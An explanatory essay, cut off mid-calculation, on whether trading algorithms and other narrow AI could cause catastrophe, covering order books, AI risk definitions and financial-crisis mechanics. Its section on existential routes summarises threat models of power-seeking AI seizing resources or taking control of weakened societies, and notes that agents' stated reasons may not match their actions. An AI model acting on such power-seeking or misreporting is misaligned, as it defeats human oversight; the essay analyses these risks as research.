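# Whether trading algorithms and other narrow AI systems pose catastrophic risk, and whether their developers attend to it

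## Trading algorithms, narrow AI and the argument about them

A trading algorithm is a program that decides on or carries out trades in a market without a person approving each one. Computers began entering American stock orders automatically in the mid-1980s, and such programs now do most of the trading on many exchanges. They made 74% of transactions on Dutch trading venues in November 2020, according to *Algorithmic Trading* (2023), a report by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. The fastest do high-frequency trading, which means holding positions for seconds or less and competing on speed.

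Trading algorithms are among the most heavily funded examples of narrow AI, which is AI built or trained for one kind of task, such as pricing shares, and unable to work outside it. Some people argue that firms use narrow AI with little thought for rare, very large failures. Critics answer that any real danger is many generations of technology away, or that firms with their own money at stake will build safeguards. Much of this dispute depends on what a trading program can do, so it helps to follow one order from start to finish.

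### How an automated trade happens

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. In an invented example, buyers are bidding €49.99 each for 900 shares, and sellers are asking €50.01 each for 400 shares, €50.02 for another 600 and €50.04 for 1,000 more. Many of these offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker who buys 100 shares at €49.99 and sells them at €50.01 makes €2.

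The book also shows the share's liquidity, which is how much anyone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. A buy order for 100 shares takes a quarter of the cheapest offer and leaves the asking price unchanged. A buy order for 2,000 shares takes every offer on the list, at an average of just under €50.03, leaving no sellers until new offers arrive.

Now suppose a high-frequency firm's program receives this book. AFM has described the design that several such firms use, and it is simpler than the word "AI" might suggest. A model first predicts where the price is about to go, using measurable facts about the market that engineers call features. One feature is the imbalance between the two sides of the book. A common formula for it is (B − A) / (B + A), where B is the number of shares that buyers want at the best price and A is the number that sellers offer at the best price.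 Here that gives (900 − 400) / (900 + 400), or about 0.38. Another feature is the recent trend: say the price rose by €0.01 in the last ten milliseconds. A linear regression, one of the plainest models in use, multiplies each feature by a weight that it has learned from past data, and adds the results to the current midpoint of €50.00. With weights of 0.06 and 0.7, the sum is:

50.00 + (0.06 × 0.38) + (0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 50.03

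Real models have hundreds or thousands of features, many of them the same quantity over different stretches of time.

A second component turns the prediction into an order. It can use a rule as simple as buying when the predicted price is above the asking price. Here the predicted price of €50.03 is above the asking price of €50.01, so the program drafts an order for 100 shares at no more than €50.01.

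The draft order then goes through a pre-trade limit, an automatic check that makes no predictions and blocks any order above a set size, price or total exposure. If the firm allows €50,000 per order, this one, at €5,001, goes through. The exchange matches it with the market maker's offer, leaving 300 shares on sale at €50.01, and no person has looked at any of these steps.

If the prediction was right, the market maker has sold for €50.01 what it could soon have sold for €50.03, and is €2 worse off. Traders call this risk of dealing with someone better informed "adverse selection". Market makers run their own predictive models to reduce it. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) argues that better predictions let market makers narrow the gap between their buying and selling prices and keep trading in volatile periods, when human traders might have withdrawn.

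Two further controls apply to more than a single order. A kill switch stops one firm's trading program and cancels its open orders. A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading after a large price move. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on newer trading systems, notes that EU rules require investment firms to test their algorithms before use, apply pre-trade controls and monitor trading as it happens. National supervisors have not all checked these requirements in the same way, and in February the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing to make their checks consistent.

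Several controls are necessary because any single control will miss some faults. AFM describes a market maker whose program reacted to its own orders. The program placed an order, treated that order's appearance in the order book as new market information, cancelled it, and then responded to the cancellation by placing another order, repeating this cycle many times in a short period. A cap on the size of a single order would not stop such a loop.

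### Four kinds of system, and who uses them

The order for 100 shares could have come from four quite different kinds of program.

The oldest kind of trading algorithm follows fixed rules. Experienced traders decide, for instance, that a share that has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising, and a programmer writes that threshold into the code. Many execution algorithms also follow rules. They carry out an investment decision made elsewhere by splitting a large order into pieces, often to trade close to the day's average price. Hedge funds' use of algorithms of all sorts is still growing. In *Beyond the Data*, a survey by the trade publication The TRADE, about 33% of respondents traded more than 80% of the value of their trades by algorithm in 2025, up from 29% a year earlier.

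A statistical predictor replaces the traders' threshold with a model that has learned from past examples, as in the regression above, and the rest of the program can stay the same. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2022 study of several high-frequency firms in the Netherlands, found that between 80% and 100% of the firms' algorithms for shares and futures contained some machine learning, from simple regressions to neural networks. In these algorithms, the models predicted prices, and programmers had hard-coded whether each prediction led the program to buy, sell, or cancel or amend an order. The sample was small, and AFM warned against generalizing from it to all high-frequency trading.

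Reinforcement learning also trains the choice of action. A program tries out actions in a simulation or a live market, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned a numerical reward, such as profit. In one common version, the program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow each action *a* in each market state *s*, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Given the same order book, it might buy at €50.01, or it might bid €49.97 and wait because waiting earned more reward in similar states during training. The programmer chooses the possible actions but does not know beforehand which one the trained program will take.

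The AFM found no firm in its sample using reinforcement learning in 2022, though some said trading algorithms might use it in the near future. By April 2026 the regulator was describing "self-learning" models as already in use for price forecasting and order execution. That term covers both programs that only forecast and programs that choose actions, so it is unclear how many firms let reinforcement learning pick their trades.

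Agents built on language models are the newest kind. A language model learns from a vast body of text, and an agent connects one to tools such as a news feed or a brokerage account. Ren and colleagues describe agents that read market data, write an investment case, decide how much to buy and place the order, some of them with real money. Such an agent might buy the 100 shares after processing a headline about the company. It is harder to check than older programs because nobody wrote down its logic, it can carry memory from one session to the next, and the same inputs do not reliably produce the same decision. The explanation it generates for a trade also may not match what caused the trade.

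The fullest record of LLM trading agents comes from cryptocurrency. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed 3,505 accounts that users funded with real money and handed to agents for 21 days in February and March. About 16% of the accounts finished in profit. A second group of agents, trading mostly with simulated money over the summer, won 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for ordinary human traders on the same exchange. The sums were small and the results poor, but thousands of agents traded without anyone approving each order.

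Regulated finance is more cautious. According to AFM, fully autonomous trading by AI agents is "not widespread" and usually remains subject to approvals that people have designed. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents acting as supervised assistants or executing orders inside strict limits. Surveys agree:

- ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) collected 836 uses of AI from firms across the EU. Agents made up 17% of them, mostly for internal work, and firms described only 5% of all uses as highly autonomous.
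- AMF's *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), from the French regulator, found that 90% of 69 financial firms used AI or planned to within a year. Of the 106 uses that firms described in detail, agents made up 8%, and just 1% applied directly to providing investment services.

Of the 836 uses in the EU survey, ten were algorithmic trading and three were high-frequency trading. Thirteen is remarkably few if machine learning is part of nearly every algorithm at the firms in AFM's Dutch study. The sample explains some of the difference, since at least 63% of respondents had fewer than 50 employees, only eight came from the Netherlands, and, as Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* points out, answering was voluntary. The question's wording probably explains some too. AFM noticed that a trading firm may say "no" when asked whether it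 uses machine learning in its trading, but "yes" when asked whether its algorithms take any number from a machine-learning model. A count of uses also doesn't measure how much money runs through each one.

AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a survey of 323 institutions, reports that up to 75% of proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money, use AI or plan to soon, compared with 53% of institutions overall. These traders use AI to predict prices and tune their strategies. So the typical AI in a trading firm in 2026 is still a price predictor combined with hand-written rules.

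### What makes a system narrow

AFM's study of trading firms calls AI "narrow intelligence" when it is "extremely intelligent when it comes to a certain task" and limited to that task. General AI can do many kinds of intellectual work, including tasks that nobody specifically built it for. Applying the distinction to a trading system means asking separately what job it has, what it learned from, and what its operators allow it to do.

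| Kind of system | Task | Training | Permitted actions | Narrow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One trading job | None | Programmers fix each action and its trigger | Narrow, but arguably not AI |
| Statistical predictor | Forecasting a price | Past market data | Programmers fix what follows each forecast | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Raising one reward, such as profit | Trial and error in a market or simulation | Programmers supply a menu; training settles the choice | Yes |
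| Language-model agent | Whatever its instructions set | Text on almost every subject | Whatever its tools make possible | No: a general model in a narrow job |

The bottom row is hard to classify because its agents were narrow only in what they were permitted to do. In the 21-day cryptocurrency run, every agent used Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model that can also write code or summarise a contract, but it could take only one action per turn, either buy, sell or observe. The same laboratory's next platform gave its agents ten tools. An operator can widen what a language-model agent does by connecting another tool, whereas a price predictor needs new code and new training before it can do other work.

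*The immediate real-world uses of Friendly AI research*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, called high-frequency trading programs "very narrow AIs" and cited the 2010 flash crash, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as a reason to work on their safety. A commenter objected that the post made the term useless by applying it to more or less any software that makes decisions. The commenter wrote that most high-frequency trading is "basically a very short-term statistical model coupled with an execution engine", and so "neither magic, nor AI".

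This describes the technology accurately and closely fits both the regression and the one-line rule. The complaint that the term can be stretched until it means nothing is also correct. If every if-then rule counts as narrow AI, so does payroll software, and a claim about careless AI developers becomes a claim about programmers in general. But a model that learns its weights from data is a standard case of machine learning, even if its task is simple, so the complaint applies more to fixed rules, which are better called "trading algorithms", than to statistical predictors.

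A program doesn't have to be AI to cause harm. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a fault in ordinary code that used no machine learning. Whether a program has learned anything is a separate question from whether it can do damage, though arguments about "narrow AI risk" often conflate the two.

### Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011

People were already discussing narrow AI as a danger in its own right by 2011. In May and June of that year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, debated the value of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small group that worked on the dangers of general AI. Trading does not come up in the telephone call and six weeks of emails that they agreed to publish (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

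Karnofsky doubted that the Institute's work would be useful by the time anyone could build general AI, since people with powerful narrow tools would probably have redone it better by then. Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to resemble Google Maps, which shows a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn suspected that such a system would be safe only while it remained narrow, and on 13 June asked how powerful a human team with such a tool might become. Tallinn added that the question was fair, having already heard "the assertion of narrow AI being an imminent danger" from a critic of the Institute.

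Tallinn passed this on without endorsing it. Narrow systems would grow stronger as algorithms and hardware improved, but their narrowness would leave them and their sponsors open to attack wherever the systems were incompetent. Tallinn did not dismiss the idea, however, and on 24 June listed "narrow ai disasters" alongside asteroids and nuclear or biological war among the events that could upset Karnofsky's expectations.

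On 21 June, Tallinn wrote that the people he had talked to who built narrow AI were "usually not aware of safety/AGI issues", and that those who were aware had often learned of them through the Institute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI.) In the same message, he put the probability that general AI would be created within the next two decades (by 2031) at 10% or more.

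Tallinn's observation is weak evidence about trading firms. It is one person's impression, now fifteen years old, from an unstated number of conversations. It also concerns a particular kind of safety. An engineer who had never heard of the Institute's worries about general AI might still have spent months making sure that a pricing program could not bankrupt the firm. The observation is only a reason to look into what developers of narrow systems attend to.

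Karnofsky's replies are as important as Tallinn's claims because they contain early versions of both standard objections. Karnofsky did not find the 10% estimate unreasonable. Karnofsky called general AI far off, but "more in technology terms than in time terms", because many revolutionary narrow systems would come first, even if all of it happened within twenty years. The next day Karnofsky added that nearly all software only makes predictions and suggestions until people connect it to something that acts, and that people don't connect it "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". Trading algorithms are a natural test of that claim, since firms had connected them to live markets decades earlier.

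### The argument and the two replies

Neither correspondent assembled these remarks into a case against narrow AI. With trading algorithms as the leading example, the case goes like this:

1. Firms put advanced narrow systems to work wherever the systems earn money.
2. Such systems can fail catastrophically.
3. The people who build and run them give little attention to the tail, meaning the outcomes that are very rare and very bad.

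*Therefore*, narrow systems already in use carry a risk of catastrophe that nobody is adequately guarding against.

According to Premise 1, profit decides where these systems are used. Trading is the clearest case because a firm can measure a program's profit daily. The pattern of use fits the premise, since AFM found that machine learning was most common in shares and futures, where trading is most liquid. The premise does not imply recklessness.

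Premise 2 is a claim about what is possible, and its plausibility depends heavily on what "catastrophically" means. The word could refer to the ruin of one firm, a financial crisis or the deaths of millions, and someone who accepts the premise for the first may well reject it for the last.

Premise 3 is about people and organisations, and it can be checked by looking at what firms test, write down and spend money on. The argument needs this premise because, if developers do study tail risks and guard against them, the argument shows only that trading is a risky business in which professionals manage the risk. It also needs premise 2, because without it the developers' inattention would do little harm.

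The critic's first reply is that present systems, such as a price predictor with four permitted actions, are too limited to cause a catastrophe. The critic adds that systems capable of causing one are many generations of technology away, and that people will have better tools for controlling them by the time they exist. This reply denies premise 2 for the systems now in use.

The second reply is an objection to premise 3 based on self-interest. A firm that trades with its own money is the first to lose money when a program fails, so it has good reason to set limits, install kill switches and test its programs carefully, whether or not anyone there has read about AI safety.

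A critic can hold either reply without the other. Someone who thinks the danger is distant can grant that developers ignore unlikely, extreme outcomes, because so far there is little there worth their time. A critic who trusts owners' self-interest to keep them careful can also accept that today's programs are dangerous, since the danger gives owners a reason to take care.

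## What counts as a catastrophe, and whether a narrow system can cause one

To test premise 2, that narrow systems can fail catastrophically, we need a scale of harm. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) grades a harm by its scope (how many people it affects) and its intensity (how badly it affects each of them). A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their lives. For failures that might begin in a market, five levels are useful.

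| Level | Measure | Can people undo it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin of a firm | Losses that use up the firm's own capital | Rarely for the owners, but the market carries on | Knight Capital, 2012 |
| Disruption of a market | Size of the price move, and time until normal trading resumes | Mostly, within hours or days | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Systemic financial crisis | Bad loans, cost of rescues, lost national output | Partly, over years | The crisis of 2007–2009 |
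| Global catastrophe | Deaths, from about 10 million | Survivors can rebuild | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| Existential catastrophe | Permanence: extinction, or lasting loss of humanity's control over its future | No | Hypothetical: a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers |

A firm that survives only because somebody rescues it still counts as ruined. Knight Capital survived in 2012, but it needed new money within days, and the investors who supplied it took most of the company.

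Economists have a fairly exact test for the third level. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, call a banking crisis systemic when banks show serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and the government intervenes heavily in response. Heavy intervention means at least three of six measures:

- freezing deposits or closing banks temporarily
- nationalising important banks
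- spending at least 3% of GDP on repairing banks
- lending banks at least 5% of what they owe to depositors and foreign creditors
- guaranteeing banks' debts
- buying at least 5% of GDP worth of their assets

Very severe losses are enough by themselves to count as a banking crisis, for instance when the banks that close hold a fifth of the system's assets. Laeven and Valencia admit that the thresholds are a matter of judgment. They count 164 such crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases.

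The line between a financial crisis and a global catastrophe is more contentious. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's 2009 review. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives "several million fatalities" and severe disruption of the global order as examples. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 probably meets the $10 trillion threshold, yet Bostrom's earlier paper listed global recessions, "even major ones", among the endurable risks.

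The choice of definition changes what premise 2 requires. If $10 trillion in losses is enough, a critic has to explain why trading programs could never cause a crisis as expensive as the last one. A proponent has to explain how a fall in prices kills people if a global catastrophe means mass death. The table uses deaths because they are what makes people worry about catastrophes, and they distinguish a pandemic from a recession.

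### From a falling market to lost lives

A fall in prices starts to hurt people outside finance when it reaches lenders. Take an invented bank that owns shares and loans worth €100 million. It has borrowed €95 million of that from depositors and others, so its own capital is €5 million, or 5% of its assets. Now prices fall by 3%. The assets are worth €97 million, the debts are still €95 million, and the capital is down to €2 million. If the bank has to keep its capital at 5% of assets, it can hold only

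2 / 0.05 = €40 million

of them. Unless it finds new capital, it has to shed €57 million of assets, by selling shares and by refusing to renew loans. When many banks do this together, their sales push prices down further, and sound businesses lose the credit they use to pay wages.

A fall in prices that lasts for months can do far more damage than a larger one that reverses the same day. If prices recover within the hour, the bank's assets are back at €100 million before it has sold anything.

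A sound bank can also fail because its customers believe it will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the sociologist Robert Merton's classic case, in which customers rush to withdraw their money and so cause the failure they expected. A false price might conceivably start such a rush if depositors took a plunge in their bank's shares as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

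Researchers have measured the next steps most thoroughly for the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Trading algorithms were not its main cause. GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), from the US Congress's audit office, points to weak supervision, new financial products and cheap credit that spurred housing investment, but notes that people still dispute how much each mattered. But a loss of credit should affect a shop or a factory in much the same way whatever caused it.

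Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of the September 2008 Economic Collapse* (2010) puts American losses at $7.4 trillion in stock wealth and $3.4 trillion in real estate wealth, with 500,000 more foreclosures than forecasters had expected. In February 2009 alone, American employers carried out 3,059 mass layoffs affecting 326,392 workers, the highest rate since the government began counting in 1995, according to figures collected by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform (2015).

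Estimates of the total cost of the 2007–09 financial crisis vary widely. GAO found studies that put lost American output at between a few trillion dollars and more than $10 trillion. *How bad was it?*, a discussion paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates the loss at $6 trillion to $14 trillion, which is 40% to 90% of one year's output, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, cited by Americans for Financial Reform, estimated $60 trillion to $200 trillion for the world.

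Much of this spread comes from one assumption. Economists usually measure the loss by adding up, year by year, the gap between what the economy would have produced on its old trend and what it did produce:

total loss = (trend₁ − actual₁) + (trend₂ − actual₂) + …

Haldane's figure is so high partly because past crises suggest that economies never recover some of the lost growth. If output stays 5% below trend for three years, the loss is about 15% of a year's output, but if it stays there for thirty years, the loss is 150%, before discounting future losses.

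Good evidence links banking crises to lost output and jobs, though the size of the losses is uncertain. The claim that the crises cause these losses needs a little caution, because a recession can have several causes and the Dallas estimate explicitly assumes that the financial crisis was to blame.

Banking crises also damage public finances. Government intervention cost Iceland and Ireland more than 40% of GDP each, and their public debt rose by more than 70% of GDP in five years, according to *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises* (2017). These were extreme cases; the median direct cost for crises between 1980 and 2011 was about 6% of GDP. GAO reports that US federal, state and local governments lost tax revenue just as they had to spend more.

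A state with strained finances can still function. Iceland and Ireland kept running courts, hospitals and elections throughout their financial crises. The evidence that such crises destroy the capacity to govern is much weaker than the evidence that they increase public debt.

The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Suicides tend to rise with unemployment, but road deaths tend to fall in recessions, and the net effect on mortality varies between countries and periods. The risk is probably greater in poorer countries with weak public services. A financial crisis could also lead to deaths through its political effects. The Depression of the 1930s helped the Nazis take power in Germany, and the war that Germany then started killed tens of millions. This history makes it hard to rule out a financial crisis contributing to a global catastrophe, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because so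 many other causes and decisions came between the bank failures and the war.

### Why people can reverse most financial losses

A trading loss usually begins as a transfer. When a faulty program pays €50 for something worth €40, the seller gains the €10 that the buyer loses, and no physical assets are destroyed. An exchange can sometimes reverse the transfer by cancelling trades at plainly mistaken prices. American exchanges cancelled thousands of such trades after the flash crash, but Knight had to keep most of its bad trades.

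If the trouble spreads to banks, a central bank can lend them cash against assets that are hard to sell quickly. The banks can then pay departing depositors without having to sell those assets in a falling market. The loan doesn't replace lost capital, so the invented bank above would still need €3 million from shareholders or the government to get back to €5 million of capital and €100 million of assets.

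During the bank failures of 2023, the authorities combined emergency lending with guarantees. On 9 March, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, nearly a quarter of its deposits. According to Laeven and Valencia, the Federal Reserve then opened a new lending facility on favourable terms, and the authorities protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also suffered a run. Emergency lending peaked at about 1% of American banks' liabilities. In Switzerland, the central bank lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs, about a fifth of Swiss GDP, before its rival UBS took it over with a state guarantee. Neither episode meets the definition of a systemic crisis in Laeven and Valencia's database.

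This is good evidence that quick intervention can stop a run, even one sped up by online banking. It also means that a count of systemic crises leaves out some near misses, because the definition depends partly on how much help the banks needed.

Rescues also cost money. According to GAO, the American government supplied hundreds of billions of dollars in capital and more than a trillion in emergency loans during 2007–2009. Much of that money was repaid, and Pew Charitable Trusts quote an early official estimate of $73 billion for the net cost of the main rescue programme. But repayment could not restore the output lost in the meantime or the years people spent out of work.

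All of this relies on working institutions: exchanges with records of who traded what, a central bank whose money people accept, and a treasury that can borrow. A financial crisis is reversible as long as these institutions survive it. Some existential risk researchers have recently examined what happens if they have already weakened when the crisis arrives.

### Sudden and gradual routes to the worst outcome

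In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human abilities. The standard example is an imaginary AI that seizes the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

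Trading programs fit the decisive version poorly. Kasirzadeh notes that the broader argument also covers narrow systems if they have "extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains", but the price predictors that trading firms use have no such capabilities.

The accumulative version requires much less of any one system. Several kinds of AI must cause problems in different parts of society, and those problems must make each other worse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, rival blocs have split the world economy, and fabricated media have ruined public debate. Trading systems react to each other so fast that they produce "cascade failures", which go beyond flash crashes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and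 regional conflicts grow into wars that governments are too overwhelmed to stop.

In this scenario, trading programs help weaken the economy before the blackout, and the markets then worsen the shock. The programs do not start the collapse, and they contribute fairly little compared with mass unemployment. Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a possible sequence of events and assigns it no probability.

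Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related case in a form that is easier to test. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse, and Bales divides the threat into three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms. Those harms will interact, so that their combined effect H is much greater than the sum of what each would do alone:

H(all together) ≫ h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

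And the combined effect will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports the second claim by arguing that some harms could undermine society's capacity to respond to challenges, including the other harms. Dealing with one harm can use up resources that the others need. Covid took up so much government and medical effort in Britain that the health service had little to spare at peak times. Repeated disasters can also produce fatigue and defeatism. Bales adds that inequality can cause unrest, that wealth can insulate powerful people from harms they might otherwise act on, and that disinformation can prevent agreement about what is wrong.

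A systemic financial crisis fits this mechanism well, although Bales does not discuss one. A government that has just spent 40% of GDP on its banks has less money and less ministerial time to respond to a pandemic or repair a power grid. This is the strongest argument for including trading failures in a polycrisis.

Trading has less to do with the third claim. Bales offers three routes from polycrisis to existential catastrophe, and calls each of them speculative:

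- A few people or states gain extreme and lasting power, with help from autonomous weapons and surveillance.
- Institutions hand over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer steer society. One of Bales's examples is an AI that trades to enrich a single company while other systems serve other narrow interests.
- Power-seeking AI takes control of a society too weak to resist.

The second and third routes need AI far more capable and widespread than today's price predictors, and Bales assumes that such AI will arrive. The first may need only narrow systems, but ones built for surveillance and combat. Trading programs could add to the accumulated harms but could not cause the final step.

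Jedlička objects that all these scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that corrects it, so society slides into disaster with hardly any organised opposition. This is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to better regulation before setting that possibility aside to concentrate on what could go wrong. But the accumulative argument does assume that damage outpaces repair. If disruptions remove an amount *d* of society's capacity to cope each year, and repairs restore an amount *r*, capacity keeps falling only if *d* stays larger than *r*. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales measures either quantity.

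Finance offers some evidence, mostly in support of Jedlička. The crisis of 2007–2009 left the banking system stronger, with better-capitalised banks and stricter rules. When the pandemic, supply shortages and inflation arrived in quick succession after 2020, there was no wave of systemic banking crises. Laeven and Valencia attribute this partly to those reforms and partly to prompt government action.

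Kasirzadeh also uses the pandemic to answer the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a local problem can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But the same connected world recovered from the pandemic, which killed more than 10 million people, so the example is better evidence that a problem can spread quickly than that a collapse would be permanent.

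A problem can be corrected only if somebody notices it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which extends the idea of accumulative risk to everyday use of AI, points out that gradual harms are harder to recognise and trace because no single event has to break a rule. A crash is easy to notice because every trader sees it on screen at once. If trading programs do weaken society without anyone noticing, the cause is more likely to be something slow, such as a steady loss of trust in markets.

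Trading failures could therefore contribute to an accumulative catastrophe, but only if they were large or frequent. A flash crash that reverses within the hour costs a government almost nothing, but a systemic crisis can cost it years of revenue. The argument depends on trading programs causing or deepening such a crisis. Contributing to a catastrophe also means little by itself, since droughts and bad tax policy weaken societies too. It is more useful to ask how much safer the world would be without a particular source of trouble.

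### Whether a catastrophic system has to be general

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe have general AI in mind. Two examples from outside finance suggest that a system with one small job could do comparable harm.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system's only task was to detect the heat of rocket engines from satellites and raise an alarm, so it was narrow, though probably too simple to count as AI. It had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction.

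Nobody knows how close this came to war. If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet commanders might have waited for confirmation from ground radar, but they would have had only minutes to decide, in an exceptionally tense year. Bostrom argues more generally that large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably carry a significant risk of accidental war.

The warning system was dangerous because its output went to people who commanded thousands of warheads and had almost no time to check it. Hardly any of the danger came from the system's intelligence. The same software attached to a weather station would have produced only a wrong entry in a logbook, and a more intelligent system that could tell clouds from rockets would have been safer.

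AI tools that design molecules or proteins help researchers find medicines, but the knowledge that helps a chemist avoid a toxic compound can also help someone looking for one. In 2022 the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published a study of whether technology like its own could be used to find toxic compounds. Kasirzadeh calls this research a wake-up call because such tools can substantially lower the technical barriers to making weapons.

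Here the system's ability is part of the danger, and a better tool is a more dangerous one in the wrong hands. It is still only part. The tool produces a design, and a person has to want the weapon, make it and release it. Chin accordingly classifies chemical and biological risks as deliberate misuse, by people, of a model that works well. (Much recent concern in this area is about general language models that could advise such a person, which is a separate case.)

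Neither example caused mass deaths, so they cannot show how likely such an event is, but they do show that an AI system doesn't have to be general to contribute to one. A narrow system can help cause millions of deaths when combined with weapons or people who intend harm.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, distinguish between a hazard, the vulnerabilities that let it do damage, and the exposure that brings the two together. They suggest that vulnerability and exposure may contribute most to existential risk. In 1983, the hazard was a trivial error and the vulnerability was a nuclear arsenal ready to launch. With design tools, the hazard is knowledge and the exposure depends heavily on who has access.

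A trading program places orders to buy or sell, which can change prices and move money between accounts but can physically harm people only through a long series of other events. The main vulnerability is debt. A wild price would do little harm in a share that investors own outright, but it could start the forced sales described above if the asset is collateral for loans at many banks. The danger of a trading program therefore depends less on how sophisticated it is than on how much it can trade, which markets it trades in, and who has borrowed against the assets there.

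Trading failures are more likely to be unintended and to involve many programs reacting to one another, unlike the misuse that Chin associates with biological weapons, where one actor intends the harm and the path to it is direct. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems can fail disastrously even when each component seems to work as intended.

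Generality does matter in one respect, because a general system with enough freedom might find new ways to affect the world without anyone's help, while a narrow system can damage only what people connect it to. People can refuse to make that connection, but this helps only if they understand what they are connecting.

### The levels that trading systems have reached

Trading programs have reached the first two levels. Faulty code brought Knight, a large broker, close to failure, and automated selling helped cause the 2010 flash crash in an already nervous market. The worst market disruption in which computer-driven selling played a large part was probably the crash of October 1987, when American shares fell by about 23% in a day. The American economy still grew the following year.

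Trading algorithms have not yet caused a systemic financial crisis. The crisis of 2007–2009 grew out of housing credit, and Laeven and Valencia trace most of the 13 episodes newly added to their database to shocks outside finance, such as the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014. A crisis that began with trading algorithms is still plausible, because the later steps from falling prices to lost output have all happened before. But there is no example of algorithms causing a fall in prices deep and long enough to set off those steps.

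Global and existential catastrophes are even more hypothetical. A trading failure would have to become a systemic crisis, the usual rescues would have to fail, and the damage would have to lead to mass death or permanent collapse, probably in combination with other disasters. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before. Premise 2 is therefore true of trading programs if "catastrophically" means ruining a firm or disrupting a market, but unproven if it means anything worse.

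## Tail risk, and why trained systems and their tests can miss it

According to premise 3, the people who build and run narrow systems give little attention to tail risk, the risk from very rare and very bad outcomes. But even a developer who studies a trading program's results carefully for years can miss the risk of a ruinous loss, because the results may show no sign of it.

Take an invented strategy that earns $1 million a day with probability 0.999 and loses $2 billion with probability 0.001. Its expected result, meaning the average over a very large number of days, is

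(0.999 × $1 million) − (0.001 × $2,000 million) = −$1.001 million a day

so anyone who knew the odds would refuse it. Yet the chance that 1,000 trading days, or about four years, pass without the loss is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A firm in that position has made $1 billion without a single bad day. It would need about 3,000 trading days, or twelve years, to have a 95% chance of meeting the loss at least once.

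Real strategies can look much like this. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The seller collects a fee and often has nothing to pay, but a violent price move can cost them many times that fee. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) notes that selling options can bring frequent small gains and occasional large losses.

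### What the standard risk measures show

Value at risk is the loss that a firm should exceed only with a stated small probability, such as 1%, over a stated period. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) called it the most popular measure of potential losses. If L is the day's loss, and a profit counts as a negative loss, then

VaR₉₉ = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 0.99

In the example, L is −$1 million, a profit, on 99.9% of days. Because 99.9% is more than 99%, the 99% value at risk is also −$1 million. It would still be −$1 million if the rare loss were $2 trillion.

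Expected shortfall is the average loss across the worst stated share of cases, here the worst 1%:

ES₉₉ = (1 / 0.01) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from 0.99 to 1

For the invented strategy, the worst 1% of cases consists of a 0.1% chance of losing $2,000 million and a 0.9% chance of gaining $1 million. In millions of dollars, that gives

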